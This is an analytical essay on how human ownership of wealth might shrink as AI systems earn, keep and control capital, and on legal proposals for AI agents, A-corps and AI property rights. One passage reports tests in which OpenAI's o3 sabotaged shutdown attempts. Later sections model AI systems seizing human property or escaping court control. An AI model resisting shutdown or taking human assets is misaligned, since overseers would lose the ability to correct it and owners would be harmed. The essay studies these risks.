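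Suppose humans own all the computers and rent them to three AI-run businesses, which could make $10, $15 and $30 from an hour of computing. At $10 an hour, all three rent and together keep $25. At $30, only one rents. To collect the full $55, the owners would have to charge each business exactly what the hour was worth to it. Millidge thinks landlords before industrialisation came close to this, since everyone knew roughly what a field would yield. But a manufacturer knew much better than the landlord what a site was worth to a factory, and kept the value above the rent. In a fast-changing AI economy, the businesses would know more than the people who financed them. If they could own or control money, which is a separate question, they would reinvest the earnings the owners had failed to collect.

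Call a round the time the economy takes to replace all its capital, so that everything people own at the end of a round is newly made. If a fraction a leaks in each round, the original owners' share after n rounds is

share = (1 − a)ⁿ

The next table assumes that the economy doubles in each round.

| Leakage per round (per cent) | Rounds until the share halves | Share after ten rounds (per cent) | Owners' wealth after one round, if it starts at 1 |
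|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 90 | 1.98 |
| 5 | 13.5 | 60 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 35 | 1.80 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.00 |

Millidge guesses that existing owners capture less than half of new value today, which would put them in the bottom row of the table or below it. After ten rounds at 50 per cent leakage, the economy is about a thousand times larger, but the original owners are only as rich as they were at the start. The rise in living standards that Millidge expects therefore depends on growth outpacing leakage. If the economy grew by only 5 per cent in a round and 10 per cent leaked, the owners would end up 5.5 per cent poorer.

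The length of a round matters just as much. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, cites a finding that the graphics chips used for AI lose 30 per cent of their value a year, compared with the 5 to 10 per cent that economists used to assume for capital in general. If a round takes three years, the owners' share halves in about two centuries at 1 per cent leakage and in about twenty years at 10 per cent. Assets that last longer slow the decline. If nothing wears out and the economy doubles each round by adding new assets to the old ones, 1 per cent leakage affects only the new half, and the share takes about 138 rounds to halve.

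Millidge's estimate for today is also weak evidence about machines, because nearly all of today's new owners are human. When a founder with no money builds a large company, the old rich lose part of their share, but humanity as a whole loses nothing. Trammell and Patel expect this turnover among the rich to end once the entrepreneurs are machines that somebody owns. If those machines pass all their profits to their owners, leakage is zero and early shares can last. If they keep even 1 per cent, Millidge is right that early shares will not last, although their decline could take centuries.

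### When some wealth flows back

Millidge's arithmetic moves wealth in one direction only. Governments could tax machine-held wealth, however, and AI systems might have to buy land and other things from people. The following extension is an invented illustration and does not come from Millidge. Let a be the fraction of human-held wealth that passes to machines in each round, and b the fraction of machine-held wealth that passes back. If humans hold a share h, then

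next share = h × (1 − a) + (1 − h) × b

The share stops changing when the two flows are equal, at

h = b ÷ (a + b)

If humans lose 5 per cent of their share each round and regain 2 per cent of the rest, their share settles at about 29 per cent. If they start with everything, they still have 63 per cent after ten rounds. To hold 80 per cent permanently, they would have to regain shares at four times the rate they lose them.

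Money that flows back to people helps preserve the human share of capital only if they invest it. If they spend a cash payment on goods from machine-held firms, the money returns to the machines within weeks. A basic income would therefore do less than universal basic capital to preserve that share.

The return flow also depends on politics. Millidge expects human political power to last longer than human economic power, and observes that welfare states have been growing. But political power might shrink along with wealth. Suppose that b equals c × h, so that humans can recover less as they own less. The human share then settles at 1 − a/c if c is larger than a, and falls to zero otherwise. With leakage of 5 per cent and c at 2 per cent, humans end up with nothing, whereas a fixed return of 2 per cent would leave them 29 per cent. With c at 6 per cent they keep 17 per cent, compared with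 55 per cent under a fixed return of 6 per cent. A tax that people write into law early, and that is hard to repeal, would therefore protect their share much better than one they must keep defending as they grow weaker.

### Shareholders who cannot check their managers

Shareholders might lose control of companies long before they lose their shares. Managers know the business and work on it every day, while most investors know little about any one company and have little reason to learn. An investor who spreads $100,000 equally over 500 companies has $200 in each, so stopping one company's managers from wasting a twentieth of its value would save that investor $10. Millidge argues that in practice owners can do little more than prevent the worst abuses.

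AI managers would make this worse. They might think faster than their shareholders, coordinate with one another more easily and run industries that no human investor understood. Millidge thinks people could still own most companies on paper after AI systems had taken over the real decisions, and that by then the change might be irreversible. Loss of control would also increase leakage, because managers nobody can check can overpay suppliers they favour or keep profits inside the company.

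However, owners would have AI systems too. If software could read a company's accounts for a few cents, even a $200 holding would be worth monitoring. Millidge's argument is therefore most convincing if shareholders can trust neither the AI systems that manage the company nor the ones that check its accounts.

### A simulated Britain

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (June 2026) shows how a steady income can turn into ownership, using the example of a foreign company that buys up Britain. The study simulates 2,000 households, a firm, a government and the rest of the world over 600 periods. The firm pairs routine workers with robots and office workers with AI. Machines gradually take over about 95 per cent of routine tasks and 99 per cent of office tasks, on a schedule the study assumes rather than predicts. Every payment is somebody else's income, so money cannot appear or vanish.

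The foreign company owns the AI and charges a licence fee equal to a quarter of the value that the office side of the economy adds. The fee is about 13 per cent of national output each period. Corporate tax barely applies to the fee, because the British firm deducts it as a cost. The study compares several taxes that might slow the company's purchases of British shares.

| Policy | Revenue (per cent of output) | Foreign share of British capital (per cent) |
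|---|---|---|
| No tax on automation | 0 | 69 |
| 15 per cent tax on robot income | 1.5 | 64 |
| 10 per cent levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51 |
| Robot tax and AI levy together | 5.2 | 48 |
| 30 per cent tax on the licence fee, paid out to citizens | 4.0 | 40 |

The robot tax achieves little because competition keeps the profits on robots low. The licence-fee tax limits foreign ownership most because it leaves the company less to reinvest and gives the money to British households. But tax treaties usually cap such taxes well below 30 per cent, and the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax its digital companies. A company could also book its fees in a low-tax country, which would raise the foreign share from 34 to 48 per cent under the study's strongest combination of taxes.

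The figure of 69 per cent depends heavily on the basic version's assumption that there is no trade in goods, so the foreign company can spend its fees only on British assets. If it takes all its fees home as goods, it ends up owning no British capital, although Britain then invests less and its output falls by a quarter or more. The study suggests that a real company might take home about half. Foreign ownership also disappears if competition between AI companies eliminates the fee, but then the government has nothing to tax. If the AI's owners live in Britain, ownership does not move abroad, but wealth at home becomes more unequal.

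The result is worse for Britain if the fee rises as AI does more of the work, with the foreign share reaching between 82 and 99 per cent. The fee is an assumption about the future, since leading AI developers were still losing money when the study appeared.

An earlier experiment in the same study counts against the view that early shares last. Foreigners start with 60 per cent of the capital but collect no licence fee. Their stake falls below 5 per cent by about period 170, because British households and a government with a budget surplus buy most of the new shares. The experiment leaves out continuing investment from abroad, so it probably exaggerates the fall. Even so, a large initial stake shrinks in these simulations, while owners with an income that rivals cannot compete away build a stake from almost nothing.

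An AI-run fund that collected the same fee and never paid it out would acquire the same share of the country in the study's accounts, although the study does not consider machine-held wealth. The British government might find such a fund easier to tax, however, if the fund were based in Britain.

Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, looks at the same leak from the households' side. Their return on savings is

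household return = return on capital + θ × (automation profits ÷ capital)

where θ is the fraction of automation profits that goes to domestic households. If capital earns 5 per cent and automation profits are worth another 4 per cent, households earn 9 per cent when θ is 1 and 6 per cent when θ is a quarter. In Bayraktar's unfavourable scenario, which combines concentrated ownership with heavy job losses, poor prospects for retraining and fast obsolescence, automation leaves households consuming less than they would without it. In the favourable scenario, with wider ownership and larger productivity gains, they consume more. A rough comparison with American data puts the United States near the boundary between the two. The scenarios change several things at once, so they do not show how much of the difference comes from ownership alone.

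### Unequal human owners

Even if humans kept every machine, most people might own very little. In a December 2025 essay on this, Trammell and Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers, but expect him to be right once machines can replace workers.

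Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth is now. It could become more unequal than that, because people hold different assets. The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to building robots. The richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares, while the poorer half own 1 per cent. Trammell and Patel suggest, as an illustration, that the coefficient for income might reach 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

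Inequality would keep growing from there if the rich continued to save more or earn more. Many fast-growing companies stay private, where small savers cannot buy in. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent now. A small difference in returns becomes large over time. If two families start with equal wealth and reinvest all their returns, the one earning 7 per cent a year will be 6.6 times as rich after a century as the one earning 5 per cent.

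Large fortunes have often ended because an heir spent them. Trammell and Patel expect this to become rarer, since families could put their wealth in trusts run by AI systems that refuse to release it. An heir who did spend the money would have no salary to rebuild it with. They conclude that nearly everything would eventually belong to those who started out richest, saved most and took enough risk to grow their wealth quickly without going bankrupt. In a later conversation with Trammell and Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, Patel discusses humans or AI systems that value accumulating wealth for its own sake. Because they would save more, their wealth would grow faster than that of anyone who wanted to spend.

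Income gaps between countries could also become harder to close. For the past 75 years poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because imported machinery and methods made their workers much more productive. If workers no longer mattered, each country's income would depend mainly on how much capital it already had. Oil and minerals would help only a little, since natural resources earn about 5 per cent of world income.

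Trammell and Patel think that a steep tax on capital is nearly the only remedy and that most countries would have to impose it together. Owners can escape a national tax by building their next machines elsewhere. An investor who starts with equal amounts in two countries and puts all new money into one needs about a decade to have twice as much there as in the other if the return is 5 per cent, but less than a year if it is 100 per cent. A country that refused to join the tax might also outgrow all the others and become too powerful for them to punish.

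The essay assumes that voters could still demand such a tax. It suggests, much as Assadi does, that people could keep some power through their ability to cause destruction, for example with engineered viruses. A reader objects in a comment that a virus threatens people much more than it threatens a state that runs on machines. Such a state would also have a reason to control its population more tightly. If the reader is right, the return flow from taxes would weaken just when people depended on it most.

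### Would capital keep its value?

*Dos Capital* and the same reader's comment, which relies on Millidge, reject the essay's assumption that humans would remain the owners. Economists have mostly disputed the essay's other claim, that capital would take nearly all income.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that labour's share can reach zero in only two ways. Either machines become perfect substitutes for people, so that no task remains in which humans have even a comparative advantage, or capital grows without limit. For capital to keep growing, investors must always find that

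value added by a machine − depreciation > the return savers require

Suppose a $100 machine adds $25 a year and savers want at least $4. If the machine loses $10 of its value each year, investors gain $15 and build more. If it loses $30, they lose $5 and stop. Albrecht argues that the rapid progress that makes AI good at replacing people also makes last year's AI obsolete, so capital's share might rise to 60 or 80 per cent and stay there. Albrecht accepts that cheaper machines would have the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

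If workers kept a fifth or more of national income, people with no capital could still save and buy some, and the gap between owners would grow more slowly. Albrecht adds that taxing capital while workers keep that share would hurt them, because investors would build fewer of the machines that make workers productive. Trammell and Patel accept that their tax would slow growth more than a similar tax would today.

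Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) presents two arguments by the economist Garett Jones that capital's share of income could fall to zero, as a thought experiment rather than a prediction. If machines always need people, an enormous increase in machines makes each one nearly worthless. If machines replace people completely, capital might become so plentiful that, like air, it has no price. The second argument seems unlikely to hold while machines need energy and land, which are scarce. But it shows a weakness in every calculation of lasting shares, because an owner could keep 1 per cent of the world's machines for ever and earn nothing from them, while the income went to whoever owned what was still scarce.

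People might also continue to pay for human work because a human does it. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* gives the example of writing and podcasts that a community can gather around, though it says this may be wishful thinking. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* finds that labour's share of income falls towards zero in every standard model of sufficiently advanced automation. Machines would far outnumber people, so the machines' owners would collect more income than workers, much as everyone outside Italy together earns more than the Italians.

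Italians earn a small part of the world's income and are not poor, so the comparison is less gloomy than it sounds. Trammell and Patel added a note in January 2026 that wages could be very high even under full automation. Workers could then live well and buy shares with some of their pay, but their savings would still be a shrinking part of all wealth if machine-held capital grew faster.

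## AI agents that earn money without an owner in charge

In Millidge's calculation, the human share of wealth shrinks because machines keep part of what they earn. No country appears to let an AI system own property, so for now any money a machine keeps must legally belong to somebody else or to nobody. But an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, can spend money it doesn't own if it has the password.

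Suppose a woman sets up an agent that collects news stories from the web and emails them to 1,000 subscribers, who each pay $10 a month. The agent spends $4,000 a month on rented computers and keeps the other $6,000 in cryptocurrency, digital money recorded on a ledger that many computers share. After three years, it would have $216,000. It approves each payment with a private key, a secret number that works like a password nobody can reset. Fagan (2026) uses a similar newsletter in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* to show that a business could keep running after everyone had lost track of its owner.

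| What happened to the owner | Who has the legal claim | Who can spend the balance |
|---|---|---|
| She died | Her heirs | The agent, and anyone who finds her copy of the key |
| She dissolved the company that owned the agent | In America, usually the company's creditors and then its shareholders; in England, the Crown | The agent, and any former employee who kept the key |
| She lost her copy of the key | She does, as before | Only the agent |

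The agent can spend the money in every row and owns it in none.

### Old property rules for a new kind of property

Courts have not yet had to decide who owns an AI agent that keeps running after its owner loses control of it. Fagan, a law professor, argues that they could settle the question with the rules they already apply to calves, lost wallets and wild animals.

Under the rule of accession, whoever owns a thing also owns what is closely connected to it. The owner of a cow owns its calf, and the owner of a deposit owns the interest. So as long as somebody can trace the newsletter agent to its owner, its earnings belong to her or her heirs.

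The rule is harder to apply if the agent creates another agent without being told to. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns the second one. Fagan disagrees. He imagines a company that tells its AI tool to profit from gaps between existing patents. The tool keeps some inventions to itself and sets up a second business, which uses them to sell medical software. Fagan would give that business to the company, because the tool could not have existed without the company and because companies that expect to lose such profits will build fewer tools. He admits that legal tradition also offers an argument against this. The philosopher David Hume thought that one part of a joint object might count for more because it was more separate and independent, as the second business is. Fagan decides between the two arguments by asking which rule would encourage more investment. By his reasoning,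 if the newsletter agent started a sports edition unasked, the agent's owner would own that too.

Losing a key is not the same as abandoning the money. Courts generally want evidence that an owner meant to give the property up. Under American law, someone who finds a banknote dropped on a restaurant floor may keep it, but if a wallet is left there, the restaurant must hold it for a time in case its owner comes back. Fagan thinks an untraceable agent is more like the banknote, since its owner cannot retrace her steps to it. He also compares it to a captured wild animal that escapes and, after it has been free long enough, belongs to nobody again.

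These comparisons fit the agent's code better than its money. A finder usually has to return lost property if the true owner turns up, and a public ledger shows where the $216,000 is. An heir with good records would probably have a stronger claim to the money than a stranger who broke into the agent.

If nobody can trace the agent, Fagan would base ownership on where it runs. An agent on a company's private server would belong to that company, since it probably came from there. If it runs on a cloud service such as Amazon's, it would belong to the first person to get past the agent's encryption and take control, because Amazon has no more reason than anyone else to improve a newsletter running on its machines. This rule of first possession would quickly give the agent an owner who could sell it, improve it and pay its taxes.

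Fagan does not think that giving lost agents to finders would discourage people from building them. A developer who expected a 10 per cent chance of losing a $100 agent would value it at $90, and would not build it for $91. But people seldom expect to lose things by accident, so Fagan assumes that developers treat the chance as about zero. That assumption would be less safe if agents often went missing.

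First possession has its own drawbacks. Several people may pay to attack the same encryption when only one can win. American law also makes such break-ins a crime, so legislators would have to create an exception, and thieves could abuse it by stripping the records from a working agent and claiming to have found it. Some agents would also hold too little money to be worth breaking into. If breaking into the newsletter agent cost $300,000, its balance would fall $84,000 short, and nobody would try unless a bounty made up the difference. Fagan prefers bounties to a law that makes the government the owner of every stray agent. Such a law would have no practical effect until somebody secured the agent's code, and it would discourage the people most likely to try.

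Some owners would deliberately make their agents untraceable to avoid tax. At a tax rate of 25 per cent, the newsletter owes $1,500 a month and keeps $4,500. An identical newsletter with no traceable owner could cut its price from $10 to $8.50, pay no tax and still keep $4,500. Its creator might secretly collect the profits. Fagan argues that letting an agent own itself and pay its own tax would not solve this, because the agent could set up untraceable agents just as a person could.

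### What the law allows

The European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic persons" in 2017, but in 2020 it said that AI systems have no legal personality. Several American states have banned legal personhood for AI. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Idaho passed the first of these laws in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and in June bills were pending in five other states. Fox News reports that Utah's law stops courts and government bodies from recognising an AI system as a legal person. An animal-rights group has challenged the law because it also covers animals.

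Legislators have given different reasons for denying AI legal personhood. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* quotes one from Idaho as saying "[w]e don't want our children to be inferior to artificial intelligences". Others want to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents. California addressed that concern without mentioning personhood, in a 2025 law that bars developers from defending a lawsuit by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously (Random Lengths News, *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Children Online From AI*, 2025).

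A ban on AI personhood may not stop an AI system from running a company, because the company is already a legal person and can own the wallet in its own name. Idaho's statute, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, expressly preserves the status of corporations and other business entities that the state recognised before July 2022. Ordinary corporations are poorly suited to this, since Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires directors to be human. A limited liability company (LLC) is more flexible. Its founder could sign an agreement that binds the company to follow a program's decisions, and then resign as its only member.

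The model law on which many states base their LLC rules dissolves a company that has had no members for 90 days. Fagan points out that the law does not forbid founders to change this deadline. New York allows 180 days or whatever period the operating agreement specifies. It is uncertain whether a court would accept an LLC set up to have no members permanently. Ohio's pending bill would close much of the gap by barring AI systems from owning property and holding decision-making roles in companies, according to News From The States.

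### A bot with a wallet

The best-known AI system with its own wallet is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the New Zealand researcher Andy Ayrey ran on the social network X. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. That autumn a stranger created a joke cryptocurrency, the bot promoted it, and the coin's total value briefly passed $1 billion. Supporters also sent coins to the bot's wallet, and newspapers called the bot the first AI millionaire.

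But Ayrey controlled the wallet and reviewed the bot's posts before they appeared. The bot could attract money but could not spend it without him. The newsletter agent would be different only because it alone had the key.

### What a court can reach

A judge can declare the agent's contracts void and award the $216,000 to the owner's heirs. To carry out the order, officials need a key, a machine or a person they can compel. In 2021 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) used the private key to a bitcoin wallet to recover most of the bitcoin that Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, had paid to hackers.

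In 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a set of programs that mixes people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. Two years later a federal appeals court ruled that programs nobody could alter or control were not property that the Treasury could block. The programs kept running, but governments could still prosecute their developers. A Dutch court convicted one of money laundering in 2024, and an American jury convicted another on a conspiracy charge in 2025.

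The newsletter agent would be much easier to stop than Tornado Cash, which runs on the many computers that maintain the ledger. The agent needs a rented computer and an email service, and a court can order either supplier to cut it off. But if the rented computer held the only copy of the key, switching it off could destroy the key and leave $216,000 on the ledger that nobody could ever spend. The surviving share would then be zero for both the state and the heirs. Officials would need to extract the key and move the money to their own wallet before switching the computer off. Securing the money would be easier if the agent kept its savings in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency that a company promises to exchange for dollars, because the largest issuers can freeze a balance without the holder's key.

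Copies make all of this harder. Copying a model reduces its developer's income, but copying an agent also increases the number of machines that can spend the same money. Suppose the agent has ten copies in five countries, each with the key. Whichever copy signs a payment first can take the whole balance, so police who seized nine machines could still lose all the money to the tenth. If the agent instead required six of the ten copies to approve each payment, police who seized five could stop the other five from spending the money but could not collect it themselves.

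An owner may have an advantage over the police if she kept an old backup that contains the wallet's key. Her position is worse if each copy of the agent has opened its own wallet. Under the doctrine of accession she would own all ten copies, but she would first have to find them and prove that they came from hers. She will have little evidence if a copy has changed its name, host and writing style, and that copy may also be competing with the original for subscribers.

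### Which AI did it?

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates how hard it could be to tell which AI system is responsible for an action. In its story, set in 2030, a man lets an AI system improve his home internet connection. The system makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a rival company's model and hires some cheaper ones. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because his network has been using a defence contractor's. Some of the AI systems involved no longer exist, the rest deny responsibility, and nobody can identify which one approved the connection.

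The law would need a way to identify the person each program worked for, which Arbel and colleagues call thin identity. They argue that it would also need thick identity, a way to tell which programs pursue the same goals and so act as one agent. Otherwise a penalty may fall on the wrong agent. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, whose neighbours blame Anna whenever either misbehaves. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna may confess to protect Betty, and only punishing both will deter them.

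It is hard to say which of these cases AI copies resemble. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged attempts to shut it down in 79 of 100 early trials. The models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the instructions said they were the only copy. Some models may therefore treat a copy as a partial substitute for themselves, though they may only have been reacting to more dramatic wording.

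### A company run by AI and owned by people

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal form that would avoid having to settle such questions. An algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, would have AI managers and human owners, whose names it would have to disclose. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. A manager would sign every action with the company's digital key, and could give other programs limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. Anything signed with a valid permission would count as the company's act, so the company could not escape a debt by blaming a rogue copy of the AI. The owners could normally lose only what they had invested, though courts could hold them personally liable for fraud or for leaving the company without enough money to pay its debts.

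The proposal relies on self-interest to group programs into agents. AI systems need money and computers whatever their goals, so a manager has good reason to share the key only with programs that share its goals. A program it misjudges can spend the company's money on something else. Companies that make this mistake will tend to go bankrupt, and those that survive should behave like single agents that a fine can deter. A copy that escaped without a company would be "unbanked", with no lawful way to own money and few reputable firms willing to rent it a computer.

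If the newsletter belonged to an A-corp, the dead woman's heirs could find her name in a public register and inherit her shares. The register would also list the public half of the company's key, which banks and hosts use to check its signatures. If the AI manager refused to cooperate, a court could presumably replace the listed key, and firms that checked the register would stop obeying the manager. But a cryptocurrency ledger checks only the private key, so whoever had the old one could still move the $216,000. Human owners would be much safer if the company kept its money in a bank.

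The scheme also needs nearly everyone to take part. Money launderers would prefer not to check whom they are dealing with, and a pedestrian hit by a self-driving van never chose to deal with it. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require A-corps for important transactions and to punish businesses that skip the check. In 2018 the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki argued instead for a ban on businesses run by algorithms, because he expected them to be useful mostly for crime and to move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that a large country could control access to its customers and computers. Computers can be rented in many countries, so this would probably take a lot of international agreement.

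They also consider the objection that successful A-corps would gradually leave humans powerless. They answer that without A-corps, the profits from automation may go to the few companies that own the technology. With A-corps, governments could tax them and share out the proceeds, and voters could keep AI out of critical industries or limit the size of firms without a good record. This answer works only if people keep their political power after losing their economic power.

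Human shareholders could take the profits as dividends or close a company whose managers had other aims, which seems a stronger safeguard. However, Arbel and colleagues expect that some owners would reward good AI managers by letting them use part of the company's assets for their own goals. The managers could not legally own those assets, so the register would still list humans as the owners of everything, but those humans would control a smaller part of it with each reward.

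## Would AI systems with property rights respect human property?

Two of the researchers who designed the A-corp, which only people could own, have also proposed letting AI systems own property directly. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue anyone who harms them. Assadi wants similar rights for them, including the right to refuse work and demand wages. He says in the AXRP interview that people would then own land, data centres and companies, but not the AI systems themselves. He would limit these rights to systems whose goals stay much the same from one task to the next, which he thinks excludes Claude 4.5 Opus, a leading model when he spoke.

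Both proposals are meant to protect people. A system that owns nothing and expects its owner to switch it off has little to lose by rebelling, while a system with savings depends on the laws that protect those savings. But a system could value its own property and still take everyone else's, and supporters of AI property rights disagree about what would stop it.

### Trade, taxes and precedent

Salib and Goldstein argue that trade can give AI systems a reason to keep the peace with people. In their model, people and AI systems can each try to destroy the other. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if neither does, each gets 3,000. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had. Contracts let them trade instead, and each completed exchange gives each side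 another 3. After 1,667 exchanges, the gains from trade alone exceed the 5,000 from a successful attack.

These numbers are only illustrative, but the result depends on patience more than Salib and Goldstein suggest. They leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But if each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, and attacking yields more. For trade to yield more than attacking, the discount has to be below 0.06 per cent per exchange. With one exchange a day, that is about 20 per cent a year, so two sides that traded often would not need unusual patience.

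Salib and Goldstein say that their proposal protects people in the long run only if human work stays valuable to AI systems. They think it might, even if AI systems become better than people at everything. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour still gains by paying an accountant $300, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. An AI system short of chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its computing for harder problems. But if electricity were the scarce resource, feeding and housing human workers would use up electricity the system needed. Salib and Goldstein accept that the system would then do better to seize the power supply and let people starve.

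On another view, people could live among AI systems as pensioners live among taxpayers. Americans with six-figure salaries give roughly a fifth of their income to older people, most of them strangers. They do so because hiding or emigrating would leave them worse off, though they might leave if the rate were 99 per cent or the law barred them from working. AI systems that prospered under human laws might tolerate a moderate tax for the same reason. The economist Robin Hanson's *Prefer Law To Values* (2009) similarly compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in, where it matters most that the inhabitants obey the law. People would not need to work in either case, but AI systems would lack taxpayers' personal reasons for supporting the old.

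Assadi expects AI systems to leave human owners' property alone because each would see that its own property could be taken next. His argument does not depend on people working or on AI systems being fond of them.

### How the precedent would protect people

Assadi considers AI systems that have savings and trade with one another. Their savings are worth something only while others respect their ownership. The systems differ in ability and better ones keep appearing, so a system that does valuable work today can expect to be replaced and then to live on what it owns, as people would. If the strongest systems took human property on the grounds that people no longer produce anything, an ageing system would see that it could be treated the same way, so it would oppose the seizure even if it sold nothing to people and cared nothing for them. The strongest systems have less to fear, but they would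 hold back because they need the weaker ones as workers and customers.

A system with strange goals could follow this reasoning too. Assadi uses the standard example of an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It might like to own the whole world, but if it could not win a revolution alone, it could get more paperclips by working, investing and buying them. He also denies that respect for property comes from human instinct. Hunter-gatherers typically shared their kills, and ridiculed, shunned or even murdered good hunters who refused. He argues that large societies protect property because it helps strangers cooperate, and that AI systems would need it for the same purpose.

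He considers three rules that could replace the present one: property rights only for a single dominant AI, only for the systems best at coordinating, or for all AI systems but no people. The last is the hardest to rule out. The collapse under war communism does not rule it out, because AI systems could take everything from people and still enforce strict property rules among themselves.

### What a taker would gain

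The following calculation is an invented illustration and does not come from Assadi. Let h be the human share of all wealth. If AI systems take it and divide it in proportion to what each already owns, each of them increases its holdings by

gain = h ÷ (1 − h)

If humans own 5 per cent, the gain is about 5.3 per cent. Now suppose that a system's property is safe if it respects human ownership, but that joining the seizure creates a chance p that it will later lose everything, including what it took. Joining leaves it worse off on average when

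(1 − p) × (1 + gain) < 1

which is true whenever p is larger than h. With a human share of 5 per cent, any chance above 5 per cent of losing everything would therefore deter it.

| Human share of wealth (per cent) | Gain to each taker (per cent) | Chance of later losing everything that cancels the gain (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 5 |
| 20 | 25 | 20 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 90 | 900 | 90 |

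If humans own half of all wealth and AI systems own the rest, taking the human half doubles the systems' holdings, and only a chance of ruin above 50 per cent would deter them. Few systems would believe the danger was that great, so in practice the deterrent fails. It also weakens if fewer systems share the proceeds. Suppose humans own 5 per cent of wealth, the takers own 20 per cent and bystanders own the rest. Taking the human share would increase the takers' wealth by 25 per cent, so the chance of ruin would have to exceed 20 per cent to deter them. If the bystanders also took part, a chance above 5 per cent would be enough.

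The precedent therefore protects people least at the beginning, when they own nearly everything. AI systems would still need human workers then, so the trade that Salib and Goldstein describe might protect human owners for a while. The dangerous period would come if human work lost its value while people still owned a large part of the economy, because neither argument offers much protection then.

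Dilution of human ownership would shorten that period. A reader of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a forum post about Salib and Goldstein's article, asked whether capable AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that this depends partly on whether people keep an advantage in producing some goods. Assadi told AXRP that he expects AI systems to control most property eventually, whether or not the law gives them rights, because they will earn more and invest it. If he is right, people will own a shrinking share, but there will also be less to gain from taking what they still own.

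### Excluding only the useless

In the AXRP interview, Filan objects that AI systems could take property only from owners who do no useful work, which would leave working systems with nothing to fear. Assadi replies that today's useful systems will one day be idle and still have savings, so a rule that allows taking property from the idle would eventually threaten them too.

Filan then imagines an economy in which the best systems, which will never become obsolete, do 60 per cent of the work and weaker ones do the other 40. Assadi thinks the weaker systems might respond to a seizure of human property by striking or demanding higher wages. How much this would deter the best systems depends on how long a strike lasted. Suppose total wealth is worth five years of output and humans own 5 per cent of it, or three months of output. If 40 per cent of production stopped, the loss would reach that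 amount only after seven and a half months. A shorter strike would cost the best systems less than they gained from the seizure, even if they bore the whole loss.

The best systems might also kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, an option no human conqueror has had. Assadi answers that the weaker systems could destroy their computers first, which is easier than destroying land. He adds that small, cheap models may always suit repetitive work best, in which case the conquerors would just have to build more of them. Filan suspects that people would guard computers better as they became more valuable. Both treat the question as open.

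Japan's land reform supports Filan's objection, because it left most other owners unafraid. The line between people and AI systems would be at least as clear as the reform's one-hectare limit. Assadi thinks this line would matter less if many kinds of AI system worked in mixed organisations with people, because an AI might then have more in common with its human partners than with a rival AI. Denying AI systems any rights would make the line more obvious and give them a shared grievance. He mentions Haiti, where a slave revolt succeeded and the new ruler ordered the killing of the remaining French in 1804.

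Hanson gives similar advice in *Chalmers Reply #2*. He wants the institutions that keep the peace between AI systems and people to also keep it among AI systems. If everyone used the same court and land register, deleting the humans' entries would cast doubt on the AI systems' entries too. Sharing institutions would raise p, but AI systems could prepare separate ones before they seized anything.

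### Systems with no successor

The fear of losing their own property next would restrain AI systems only if they expected to retire someday. Filan suggests that engineers might design AI systems to be easy to upgrade, so that old ones could keep working instead of retiring. Assadi asks why people could not be upgraded too. Filan thinks this would be harder, because brains did not evolve to be modified, while developers can inspect an AI system and know how they trained it. Even if upgraded people could still do useful work, many human owners might refuse to change themselves that much.

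If a system is sure that nobody will ever surpass it, p is zero and any gain is worth taking. Only the reaction of weaker systems could then restrain it. Filan points out that technology might eventually reach physical limits, leaving a final, best kind of AI. Assadi thinks this is far away, and that even then tastes and management methods would keep changing and could make a technically perfect system obsolete.

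The fear of being next could restrain AI systems only while nobody knew which generation would be the last. Suppose everyone knew it would be the tenth. The tenth generation could take the ninth's property without fear of losing its own to a successor. The ninth would expect to lose its property however well it behaved, so it would gain nothing by setting a good example and would take from the eighth. The same reasoning would apply to each earlier generation, back to the first. Salib and Goldstein note that, for this reason, cooperation in their own model needs an uncertain end.

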